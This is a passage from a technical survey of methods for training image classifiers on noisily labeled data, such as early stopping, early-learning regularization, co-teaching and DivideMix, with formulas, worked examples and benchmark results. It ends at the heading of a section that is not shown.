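A network stopped early can help find the wrong labels. Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) use this in Prestopping, a method they present in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* They stop training before the network has memorized many wrong labels, then resume from the same weights using only a "maximal safe set" of examples whose labels are almost certainly correct. They update this set every epoch, so it can take in more examples as the network improves.

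On datasets with real labeling errors, Prestopping reduced test error by 0.4 to 8.2 percentage points compared with four other methods for noisy labels. Because this comparison is not with plain training, it does not show how much pausing training contributes on its own.

Bai and colleagues selected the examples whose given label matched the prediction of an early-stopped network. The share of selected labels that were correct depended on the noise. It was 98.8% at 20% symmetric noise and 94.7% at 50%, but only 72.5% at 45% pair-flip noise, where the network had learned part of the labelers' systematic error by the time training stopped.

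### When the first minimum is not the best

Rules that stop training soon after the first minimum rely on test error falling once and then rising. In some training runs it falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite it as a sign that the harm from late training depends on the network's capacity and the optimizer.

The different speeds at which gradient descent removes errors offer one possible explanation. Suppose the network has to learn a pattern of strength $s$ along one direction, and the wrong labels add a random error with variance $v$ along that direction. If training has progressed for a time $t$ at speed $\lambda$, it has learned a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of both. The expected squared error on new data is

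$$s^2e^{-2\lambda t} + v\,(1-e^{-\lambda t})^2$$

The first term is the part of the pattern not yet learned, and the second is the label noise already learned. For a single direction, this error falls once and then rises. Two directions with very different speeds can produce two minima. In an invented example, the fast direction has $\lambda = 1$, $s^2 = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, and the slow one has $\lambda = 0.01$, $s^2 = 0.6$ and $v = 0.1$.

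| Time | Error, fast direction | Error, slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| End of training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The total error first reaches a minimum near time 1, when the network has learned much of the fast pattern and little of its noise. It then rises as the network fits the rest of that noise, and falls again as the network learns the slow pattern. Stopping at the first minimum gives an error of 0.92, while training to the end gives 0.60.

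With a validation set, a longer patience can catch a later, lower minimum and requires only more computing time. Label Wave stops at the first low point by design, so it would miss a better one later. But a second descent does not always happen, and when it does, it may not go below the first minimum. In the ResNet-18 runs of Yuan and colleagues, test error rose after its minimum and then leveled off. In the MNIST runs, the early peak in accuracy remained the best result over 200 epochs.

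### Noise rates at which stopping early still wins

Comparisons between papers suggest that early stopping adds about 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under heavy symmetric noise. The residual network of Li, Zhang and colleagues ended training at 58.5% with half of the labels random and at 27.3% with 80% random. Bai and colleagues reached 70.8% with ordinary early stopping at a nominal 50% noise rate, and Yuan and colleagues reached 37.5% at their best epoch at a nominal 80%. The networks are similar, but the training settings differ and the way of drawing labels may too, so these gains are rough.

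At low noise rates the gain can vanish. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derived an exact condition for a kernel model with two classes, where a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random. Half of these random labels are correct by chance, so the noise rate is $\varepsilon/2$. The kernel has one component of strength $\mu_1$ that learns the shared rule and another of strength $\mu_\star$ that allows it to fit individual labels. Stopping early helps only if

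$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}$$

The right-hand side is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20%, 0.44 at 50% and 0.16 at 80%, so stopping helps a larger set of kernels as the share of random labels grows. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, the boundary lies at 26% random labels, or 13% wrong ones. It does not depend on the number of training examples. Above the boundary, the model gains only a few tenths of a percentage point from stopping at the best time, and a well-chosen penalty on the size of the fitted function does better than any stopping time.

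The formula does not transfer to deep networks, but the experiments that prompted it support the same conclusion for large ones. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks lost almost no accuracy after fitting all the random labels, even when trained for up to 2,000 epochs with the usual image augmentation and a shrinking step size. In a residual network, this held for every share of random labels tested, up to 80%. However, the random labels were on automobiles, and the test contained only cats and dogs. When the researchers instead randomized the labels of cats and dogs, they did so for 20% of the training set, which made only about 10% of the labels wrong. Some architectures still lost visible accuracy late in training.

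These experiments are therefore consistent with the gains at 40% noise and above on ten classes, but they show that early stopping may not help a large network when the noise rate is low. In that case, it is safer to keep training and compare the saved weights on validation data than to stop at a fixed early epoch.

### Correct examples left unlearned

Stopping early also leaves many correct labels unlearned. Bai and colleagues measured the share of correctly labeled training examples that the stopped network classified correctly. With ordinary early stopping on CIFAR-10, the share was 88.5% at 20% symmetric noise and 75.2% at 50%. At 50% noise, the network still misclassified about 6,200 of the 25,000 correctly labeled pictures. Layer-wise stopping raised the two shares to 92.7% and 81.0%, which may explain part of its higher test accuracy. With 45% pair-flip noise, ordinary early stopping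 left about a third of the correctly labeled examples unlearned.

In the MNIST runs, accuracy at the best epoch fell as the noise rate rose, so even perfectly timed stopping prevents only part of the accuracy loss caused by wrong labels.

Longer training would teach the network some of the remaining clean pictures but also wrong labels, because both still have a high loss at the stopping point. Yuan's per-example stopping has the same problem, because it shifts computation toward examples the network has not yet learned, and in a noisy dataset many of those are mislabeled. For noisy labels, Yuan's thesis therefore adds a check on how consistently the network's predictions agree with an example's label over time. Rare but correct examples are the hardest to keep, since few other pictures help the network learn them before training stops.

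## Early-learning regularization

Early stopping leaves many correct labels unlearned, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to continue training without memorizing the wrong ones. In their analysis, memorization begins once the clean examples' contribution to the gradient has faded, so a remedy should keep that contribution large and cancel that of the mislabeled examples.

Early-learning regularization (ELR) adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's prediction for every training picture, clean or mislabeled, close to a running average of its past predictions for that picture. If the network classified a mislabeled picture of a cat correctly in the early-learning phase, the term keeps its later predictions close to "cat". Unlike many other methods, ELR does not first decide which labels are wrong and then drop or correct them.

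### The loss and the targets

For each training example $i$, the method stores a target $t_i$, which has one number per class and averages the probabilities that the network has predicted so far. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-\langle p_i, t_i\rangle\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the given labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. The inner product $\langle p_i, t_i\rangle$ multiplies prediction and target class by class and adds the results. It is close to 1 when both put nearly all their weight on the same class and close to 0 when they favor different classes. The logarithm is zero when the inner product is 0 and falls without limit as it approaches 1, so training can lower the loss by making the prediction agree with the target.

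Training works as follows:

1. Set all targets to zero.
2. Run the network on a batch of pictures to get the predictions $p_i$.
3. Update the target of each picture in the batch to $t_i \leftarrow \beta t_i + (1-\beta)p_i$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the loss, treating the targets as constants.
5. Take one SGD step and go on to the next batch.

Because the targets start at zero, the term has no effect at first and becomes stronger as they grow. Each image's target is updated once per epoch. With $\beta = 0.7$, the entries of a target add up to 0.30 after one epoch, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. With $\beta = 0.9$, they add up to only 0.65 after ten epochs. Storing the targets takes 500,000 numbers for CIFAR-10, which is negligible, but would take about 1.28 billion for ImageNet.

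### How the term changes an example's pull

The gradient has the same form as for plain cross-entropy, except that $p_i - y_i + \lambda g_i$ replaces the residual $p_i - y_i$. The entry of $g$ for class $c$ is

$$g_c = \frac{p_c\,\big(\langle p,t\rangle - t_c\big)}{1-\langle p,t\rangle}$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, $\langle p,t\rangle$ is a weighted average of the target's entries. The entry $g_c$ is negative for any class whose target is above this average, so gradient descent raises that class's score.

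Suppose a network sorts pictures into cat, dog and truck, and someone has mislabeled a picture of a cat as "dog". The network gives cat a probability of 0.7, its target for cat is 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 3. The inner product of the prediction and the target is $0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59$, where the last two terms come from dog and truck.

| | Cat (true class) | Dog (given label) | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
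| Prediction $p$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target $t$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy residual $p - y$ | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Regularization $\lambda g$ | −1.08 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Sum | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.46 |

Training on this picture with cross-entropy alone lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, which is the first step toward memorizing the label. With the extra term, training raises the cat score, hardly changes the dog score and lowers the truck score.

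The term also increases the gradient on clean examples. If the same picture were labeled "cat", its gradient entry for cat would be −0.30 with cross-entropy alone and −1.38 with the term. The relative difference grows later in training. When the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and the target has reached 0.95, with the rest split evenly, the cross-entropy entry has shrunk to −0.02 but the sum is still −0.81, so the picture continues to affect the weights long after the network has learned it. When Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with 40% label noise, the regularization term likewise replaced cross-entropy as the main source of the gradient on clean examples, and the two terms canceled on mislabeled ones.

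How far the cancellation goes depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 1$, the entry for the true class of a mislabeled example simplifies to

$$\frac{p_c\,(1-t_c)}{1-\langle p,t\rangle}$$

which is never negative. The term can then weaken the push against the true class, but it cannot reverse it. In the cat example, the entry is 0.34, about half of the original 0.70. Liu and colleagues searched for good settings and chose $\lambda = 3$ for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, 1 for class-dependent noise, and 7 for CIFAR-100.

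### Why similar penalties still end in memorization

The more usual way to hold one set of probabilities near another is to penalize their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same targets. The residual then becomes

$$(p-y) + \lambda\,(p-t)$$

For the mislabeled cat, this gives (0.40, −0.50, 0.10), so the update still lowers the cat score and raises the dog score. The penalty is also counterproductive on clean examples, because a running average lags behind a rising prediction. When the network gives a clean cat a probability of 0.98 and the target is 0.95, the penalty pushes the cat score down.

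This penalty is equivalent to training on a blend of the given label and the target, $(y+\lambda t)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 3$, the blend is one quarter label and three quarters target. If the network fits this blend, its prediction for the mislabeled cat settles at 0.60 for cat and 0.325 for dog. Once the target has drifted to that prediction, the next blend is 0.45 for cat and 0.49 for dog, which puts the wrong label ahead. The experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise matches this calculation. A larger $\lambda$ delayed memorization but did not prevent it, and the network overfitted its initial estimates, right or wrong, before it memorized the wrong labels.

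Computing the targets without adding a term to the loss does not help either, because the running averages then follow the network's predictions with a delay. In another run at the same noise rate, the averages' accuracy on validation data eventually dropped as the network memorized the wrong labels.

The averaging also matters. With $\beta = 0$, the target is the current prediction, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise fell to 38%, compared with 74% for plain cross-entropy. A likely reason is that the term then strengthens whatever class the network favors in its first few steps, before it has learned anything.

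### ELR+

Liu and colleagues also built a stronger version, ELR+, by adding three existing techniques:

- Weight averaging computes the targets with a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. Its predictions fluctuate less.
- Two networks train side by side, and each gets its targets from the other, so that a network is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. At test time, the method combines the outputs of both.
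- Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, such as 75% of a cat photograph and 25% of a truck photograph, with labels and targets blended to match.

To see what each technique adds, they trained on CIFAR-10 with every combination of the three.

| Techniques added to ELR | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 72.5% |
| Second network only | 91.9% | 73.5% |
| Weight averaging only | 92.1% | 76.5% |
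| Mixup only | 91.1% | 81.4% |
| Weight averaging and mixup | 93.0% | 87.2% |
| All three | 93.7% | 88.6% |

The three techniques together add less than 3 points of accuracy at 40% noise but 16 points at 80%, where mixup alone accounts for 9. Mixup also helps networks trained without ELR. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, it raised a cross-entropy network's accuracy from 62.9% to 71.6%. Much of ELR+'s advantage under heavy noise therefore comes from a technique unrelated to early learning.

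ELR+ took 2.3 hours to train on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as ELR, while DivideMix took 5.4 hours on the same hardware.

### Accuracy on noisy benchmarks

The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-34. The last column uses a different schedule, cosine annealing, in which the step size shrinks gradually over ten epochs, jumps back up and shrinks again.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | ELR | ELR, cosine annealing |
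|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.98% | 91.16% | 92.12% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.88% | 89.15% | 91.43% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 53.82% | 73.86% | 80.69% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 80.11% | 90.12% | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.20% | 68.28% | 68.43% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 18.10% | 29.78% | 30.27% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 42.74% | 73.26% | 73.73% |

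ELR gains most on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, where its accuracy at 40% noise is only a point below its accuracy at 10%. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, it still misclassifies 70% of the test images. The schedule adds nearly 7 points to ELR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise.

The gain is smaller on Clothing1M, whose label errors come from real web pages. ELR reached 72.87% accuracy against 69.10% for cross-entropy, and ELR+ reached 74.81%, about the same as DivideMix at 74.76%. Liu and colleagues also trained on 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. ELR+ was slightly ahead of DivideMix on WebVision's validation images, at 77.78% to 77.32%, but about 5 points behind on ImageNet images of the same classes.

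The comparisons use different kinds of score. Liu and colleagues copied most results for rival methods from earlier papers. On the CIFAR datasets, the figures they quote beside ELR+ are the highest accuracy each method reached at any epoch, which requires knowing when to stop training. They scored ELR+ both by this peak accuracy and by a stricter procedure. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, its peak accuracy was 1.0 to 3.5 points higher. By peak accuracy, ELR+ and DivideMix are within about 0.3 points of each other at noise rates of 20% to 80%, and ELR+ leads by 2.7 points at 90%.

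The cross-entropy figures in the table above also look like peak scores, since the 81.88% at 40% noise is close to what Label Wave achieved at that rate. If so, ELR's gain over cross-entropy trained to the end is larger than the table shows.

A small replication by four master's students supports this reading. In *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data*, Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture with the same settings. At 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy reached 72.3% accuracy and ELR 84.9%. Both figures are lower than in the original, but the gain is more than 12 points instead of 4. The cross-entropy network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50, while the ELR network memorized only a small share.

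The students then used ELR on 63,000 product pictures from CDON, a Swedish online shop whose staff estimated that sellers put 10% to 20% of products in the wrong category. After the students tuned the settings and switched to an optimizer designed to find flatter minima, the network agreed with 93.4% of the shop's own labels on held-out products, but they had no clean test labels. If 10% to 20% of the labels were wrong in unpredictable ways, even a perfect classifier would agree with only 80% to 90% of them. Either the chosen categories were cleaner than average, or the network had learned some of the sellers' habitual mistakes, so the 93.4% is weak evidence of how well ELR corrects wrong labels.

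### When the early predictions are wrong

ELR's targets come from the network itself, so they are only as good as its early predictions. A simplified case shows how the term treats a mistake. Suppose there are two classes and the target has caught up with the prediction. The network gives probability $p$ to the class that is not the example's label. The entry for that class is then

$$p + \frac{\lambda}{2}(1-2p)$$

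which is zero when $p = \lambda/(2\lambda-2)$. With $\lambda = 3$, the threshold is 0.75. If the network is more than 75% confident in the other class, training strengthens that prediction against the label. If it is less confident, the label gradually wins. With $\lambda = 7$, the threshold falls to 0.58. Real targets lag behind the predictions, so the threshold also depends on how the predictions have changed.

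This calculation does not depend on whether the label is true. If the network is 80% confident that an image shows a cat, it keeps predicting "cat" whether the image is a mislabeled cat or a correctly labeled dog. Raising $\lambda$ therefore preserves more of the network's correct predictions, but also more of its errors.

In the replication by Galatolo and colleagues, ELR was 1.7 points worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 when all labels were correct, and 0.7 points worse with cosine annealing. But on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, it was at least 5 points better. The cross-entropy network reached only 83.8% there, which is low for clean labels, so the difference may be due more to the training settings than to ELR.

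A harder test uses labels produced by a model. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies a classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as computer renderings, that must adapt to another kind, such as photographs, without access to the original training data. The classifier labels the new pictures itself and then trains on those labels. Its mistakes are concentrated on certain pictures, and for some of them the probability of a wrong label approaches 1. Most loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels assume that the true class remains the most likely label for every picture. Yi and colleagues proved that these loss functions are no longer guaranteed to tolerate wrong labels in this setting.

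They also proved that an early-learning phase can still occur. In their model, a linear classifier learns from two Gaussian clusters, and every example on the wrong side of a threshold near the boundary is mislabeled. If at most half the examples are mislabeled and the clusters are tight enough, then at some point in training the classifier assigns nearly all the mislabeled examples to their true class. The proof is weaker evidence for deep networks, because their boundaries can isolate the strip of wrong labels and a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot.

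In their experiments, the classifiers started to memorize wrong labels after a few iterations, whereas networks trained from scratch take many epochs. One likely reason is that the classifiers started from the same weights that had produced the labels. ELR still raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 74.6% on VisDA, a benchmark for adapting from renderings to photographs, and from 61.0% to 73.8% on DomainNet, which covers several styles of image. It also improved three existing adaptation methods. Setting $\beta$ to 0.99 hurt performance because the targets then changed too slowly to capture such a short early-learning phase.

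The VisDA results also differ greatly between classes. Accuracy on knives rose from 6.3% to 97.1%, but accuracy on trucks fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. Adding ELR to each of the three adaptation methods also lowered accuracy on trucks, by up to 10 points. One would expect this if the network misclassified most trucks during the phase that the targets record, although Yi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

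Clean examples from an unfamiliar source are at similar risk. In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) trained on data that combined several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and contained wrong labels. They found that methods for noisy labels often overfit the domains that are easiest to learn, because a correctly labeled sketch can look as anomalous to the network as a mislabeled photograph. Their finding is about such methods in general, but ELR's targets should be vulnerable to the same problem when the network learns to recognize photographs before sketches.

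If a network fits the wrong labels first, the targets will reflect those labels from the beginning. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that this happens on arithmetic tasks, and on MNIST when every step uses the whole training set.

### Successors and current standing

The closest successor to ELR is sparse over-parameterization (SOP), also led by Sheng Liu. *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives every training example a correction vector $s_i$ and trains the network so that its output plus $s_i$ matches the label. The correction is a difference of squares, $u_i^2 - v_i^2$, with $u_i$ and $v_i$ starting almost at zero. Gradient descent changes these numbers in proportion to their current size, so the correction stays tiny unless the mismatch with the label persists for many steps. On a clean example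 the mismatch soon disappears, but on a mislabeled one it persists, and the correction grows until it accounts for the wrong label, so the network doesn't have to fit it.

Like ELR, SOP needs the network to learn the shared pattern first, but it stores the suspected error instead of past predictions. For a simplified linear model, Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that it recovers the true solution exactly if

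$$k^2 r < \frac{N}{4\mu}$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong labels, $N$ the number of examples, $r$ the rank of the Jacobian, and $\mu$ a number that is at least 1. With 50,000 examples and a rank of 20, the condition allows at most 24 wrong labels. The experiments involve tens of thousands, so the theorem doesn't explain them.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% to 60% symmetric noise, SOP was 0.6 to 2.0 points more accurate than ELR. At 80% noise, ELR was ahead by 73.9% to 68.3%, but that lead may come from training on fewer wrong labels. The ELR figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, where a randomly assigned label could be the correct one, while the SOP experiments are described as flipping every selected label to another class. If that description is exact, 80% of the labels were wrong for SOP and about 72% for ELR.

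Results on artificial noise often conflict between papers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the artificial labels and offer human labels as a complement. The table gives test accuracy on their "worst" set for CIFAR-10 and on their human labels for CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, "worst" labels | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| ELR+ | 91.1% | 66.7% |
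| SOP+ (SOP with additional regularization) | 93.2% | 67.8% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ANTIDOTE, with the same kinds of add-ons | not given | 72.3% |

ELR+ recovers most of the accuracy lost to human labeling errors on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the best methods are now 4 to 6 points ahead of it. Nobody seems to have retrained ELR+ for these comparisons. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took its score of 66.72% from the original benchmark by Wei and colleagues. The same score, with the same margin of error, appears in *ε-Softmax* (2025) and in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025), which presents the ANTIDOTE loss function. Both papers label their figures as best-epoch accuracies, so they don't show how well a method keeps its accuracy as training continues, which is what ELR was designed to do.

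Newer methods have also surpassed ELR+ on WebVision. *XMix* (2026) reports 80.2% for its own method and lists three others above 81%, compared with 77.8% for ELR+. XMix relies on features that a network learned without any labels, so unlike ELR's targets, they cannot reflect memorized wrong labels.

The ELR term is still used as a component of other methods because it needs only a few extra lines of code and no second network. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) applies it to satellite images that can have several labels. It uses a separate term for each possible label and combines the terms with a step that corrects suspicious labels. *DELTA* (2025) uses the idea to train diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, to produce images of a requested class. It changes the training label, rather than adding a term to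 the loss, so that the gradient for the class scores is the same as ELR's.

Another approach discourages memorization without using past predictions. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attaches an extra output layer that predicts random labels. It treats the layer's success as a measure of memorization and adds a regularizer to reduce it. In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% label noise, this lowered accuracy on the wrong training labels, while accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at a strong setting of the regularizer.

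## Picking out clean examples by how early they are fitted

Early stopping and ELR train on every example. A third family of methods uses how early the network fits each example to select those whose labels are likely to be correct, and trains mainly on them.

### The small-loss rule

The small-loss rule treats examples with low loss early in training as correctly labeled. It works because the network's predictions at that stage contradict many of the wrong labels. In the earlier example with 100 pictures, the shared weight settled at a value that gave every picture's true class a probability of 0.6. A clean picture then has a loss of $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51, and a mislabeled one has a loss of $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. Any threshold between these values separates all the clean pictures from the mislabeled ones.

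Once the network has memorized the wrong labels, all the losses are close to zero and no longer distinguish clean examples from mislabeled ones. Methods that select examples by their loss therefore have to do so early and then keep the network from fitting the examples they left out.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method on this rule. (Bo Han, who led this study, is not the Han of the two-stage analysis.) It uses two networks with the same design and different random starting weights, and repeats three steps for every batch:

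1. Each network computes the loss of every picture in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share $R$ of the pictures with the lowest loss.
3. Each network takes a training step on the pictures that the other one selected.

The share depends on the epoch $T$ and the noise rate $\varepsilon$:

$$R(T) = 1 - \varepsilon\,\min\left(\frac{T}{10},\,1\right)$$

With batches of 128 pictures and a noise rate of 50%, each network trains on 96 pictures per batch at epoch 5 and 64 from epoch 10 onward. Dropping few pictures at first is safe because the networks have not yet begun to memorize wrong labels.

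As in ELR+, the exchange makes a network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. Training on a mislabeled picture lowers the loss on that picture, so a network working alone would be more likely to select it again.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, a nine-layer convolutional network reached a final test accuracy of 48.9% with ordinary training, 71.1% when it chose its own training examples, and 74.0% with Co-teaching, in which two networks choose examples for each other. With 45% pair-flip noise, the accuracies were 49.5%, 58.1% and 72.6%, so exchanging examples helped more when the label errors followed a pattern.

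Co-teaching needs the noise rate as an input, and the true rate is not always the best setting. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, dropping half of each batch gave 91.3% accuracy, dropping 62.5% gave 98.6%, and dropping 75% gave 79.4%. If a network keeps as many examples as there are clean ones, it keeps a mislabeled example for every clean one it misses. Dropping more examples leaves room for such mistakes, but if the network drops too many, too few remain to learn from.

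### DivideMix

DivideMix, the method that matched ELR+ on most benchmarks, does not need the noise rate and does not throw the suspected examples away. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train two networks on all the examples in the ordinary way, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. For each network, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the losses of all the training examples. The clean probability $w$ of an example is the probability that its loss comes from the distribution with the lower mean.
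3. Put the examples with $w$ of at least 0.5 in a labeled set, and remove the labels of the rest. Each network trains on the division that the other one produced.
4. In the labeled set, replace each label $y$ with the blend $wy + (1-w)p$, where $p$ is the network's own prediction.
5. For each unlabeled example, use the average prediction of both networks as its label.
6. Train for an epoch on mixup blends of these examples, then return to step 2.

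Suppose the lower distribution has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3 and covers 60% of the examples, while the upper one has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An example with a loss of 0.9 then has a clean probability of 0.69 and keeps its label, while one with a loss of 1.1 has a clean probability of 0.21 and has its label removed. If the first example is a picture labeled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.41 and "cat" 0.59, the blended label is 0.82 dog and 0.18 cat.

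With class-dependent noise, the network fits many of the wrong labels within the few epochs of the first step and becomes very confident, so nearly all the losses are close to zero and the mixture cannot separate them. For this kind of noise, Li, Socher and Hoi add a penalty on confident predictions during the first step, which spreads the losses out again.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels redrawn from all ten classes, which makes about 72% of all labels wrong, DivideMix finished with 92.9% test accuracy, mixup alone with 46.7%, and ordinary training with 26.1%. With 40% class-dependent noise, DivideMix finished with 92.1% and ordinary training with 72.3%.

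Removing the label blending of step 4 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points at 50% symmetric noise but by 5.8 points at 40% class-dependent noise. This is likely because class-dependent errors more often have a low loss and end up in the labeled set, where only blending corrects them.

Dividing the data takes 17 of the roughly 46 seconds that Li, Socher and Hoi report for one epoch. It requires going through the whole training set, which *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes as an obstacle to using selection on large datasets.

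### Selection by training history

The loss at one epoch fluctuates, so other methods record how the network treats each example over many epochs. The simplest record is the time when the network first fits the example. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, define the learning time of example $i$ as

$$LT_i = \min\{\,e : \hat{y}_i^{\,e-1} = \hat{y}_i^{\,e} = \tilde{y}_i\,\}$$

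where $\hat{y}_i^{\,e}$ is the predicted class after epoch $e$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ the given label. (Yuan also led the Label Wave study.) An example counts as learned once the network has predicted its given label in two consecutive epochs, whether or not the label is true. Late Stopping, a method from 2023, discards the examples with the longest learning times.

Other methods look at how stable the predictions are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, keep four running averages of the predictions for each example, from the oldest to the most recent, and compute them for two altered copies of the picture. They then sort the examples into three groups:

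- An example is clean if its loss falls from each average to the next and the two copies always receive the same class.
- It is a boundary example if its loss falls steadily but the copies sometimes receive different classes.
- It is noisy if its loss does not fall steadily.

The method keeps the labels of boundary examples but trains on them with a softer loss. When the network gives a label a probability of 0.1, the gradient of this loss is only a fifth as large as that of cross-entropy. For noisy examples, the method ignores the label and trains the two copies of the network to agree. A weakness of the test is that the loss of a mislabeled example also falls steadily while a network memorizes it.

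A third kind of record comes from an ensemble, because separately trained networks fit the same wrong label at widely different epochs. Shwartz and colleagues used this to build a filter called DisagreeNet. It computes each example's learning pace, the share of predictions across all networks and epochs that match the given label. If ten networks all learn a clean example at epoch 5 of 100, its pace is about 0.95. If they learn a mislabeled one at various times between epochs 40 and 80, its pace is about 0.4. The filter fits a two-part mixture to the paces, treats the slow group as mislabeled, and uses that group's share of the examples as its estimate of the noise rate.

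The pace is an average, so it does not measure the spread directly. The spread helps because a wrong label that one network fits early is usually fitted late by the others. Shwartz and colleagues scored the filter by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged examples that are really mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that the filter flags.

| CIFAR-10 noise | F1 with 1 network | F1 with 3 networks | F1 with 10 networks |
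|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Class-dependent, 10% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Additional networks help most when wrong labels are few or follow a pattern. After removing the flagged examples from CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Shwartz and colleagues trained a new network to 91.1% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for one trained on only the clean examples. The gains on real labeling errors were much smaller. On Clothing1M, the filter's estimate of the noise rate was 17%, less than half the usual estimate of 38%, and accuracy rose from 69% to 70.8%.

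### Wrong labels that the network fits early

All these methods treat examples that the network fits early as clean. Yuan and colleagues tested whether wrong labels among those examples do more damage than other wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise (20,000 mislabeled pictures and 30,000 clean ones) and recorded the learning time of every picture. They sorted the mislabeled pictures by learning time into five groups of 4,000 and added each group separately to the 30,000 clean pictures. This produced five training sets of 34,000 pictures, each with about 12% wrong labels.

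New networks trained on these sets differed clearly in test accuracy, which was higher the later the first network had learned the added errors. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. Since the five sets had the same noise rate, the difference must come from which pictures had wrong labels and what those labels were.

Yuan and colleagues call the early-learned errors mislabeled easy examples. In a second experiment, they trained a network on only the 30,000 clean pictures and then continued on each of the five sets. The network again learned the earliest group fastest. So these errors are easy even for a network that already knows the classes, and starting with clean data does not remove the problem.

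The pictures themselves suggest why. One is an airplane against a large stretch of sea, with the label "ship". To measure this resemblance, the researchers took the network's internal features at epoch 10, in a run with 20% instance-dependent noise, and computed two distances for each mislabeled picture:

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{mislabeled}}}{d_{\text{true}}}$$

The ratio is a picture's distance to the center of its labeled class divided by its distance to the center of its true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the mislabeled easy examples and 3.92 for the other mislabeled pictures. Of the easy ones, 53.8% were closer to the labeled class than to the true class, compared with 5.4% of the others.

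They also used influence functions, which estimate how much a training example raises or lowers the loss on clean held-out pictures. A positive score means the example raises the loss. The average score was 4.96 for the 4,000 earliest-learned mislabeled pictures, 3.01 for the 4,000 latest-learned mislabeled pictures and −2.22 for the 4,000 earliest-learned clean pictures. Both mislabeled groups were harmful on average, the early one more so, though their medians were closer, at 4.48 and 3.26.

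One plausible explanation is that a mislabeled picture that resembles the class on its label moves the boundary between two classes, which affects many test pictures, while the network can memorize a less plausible error without changing much else. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that the wrong patterns become mixed into the features the network forms first. They describe their evidence as observational and give no theory.

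### Early Cutting

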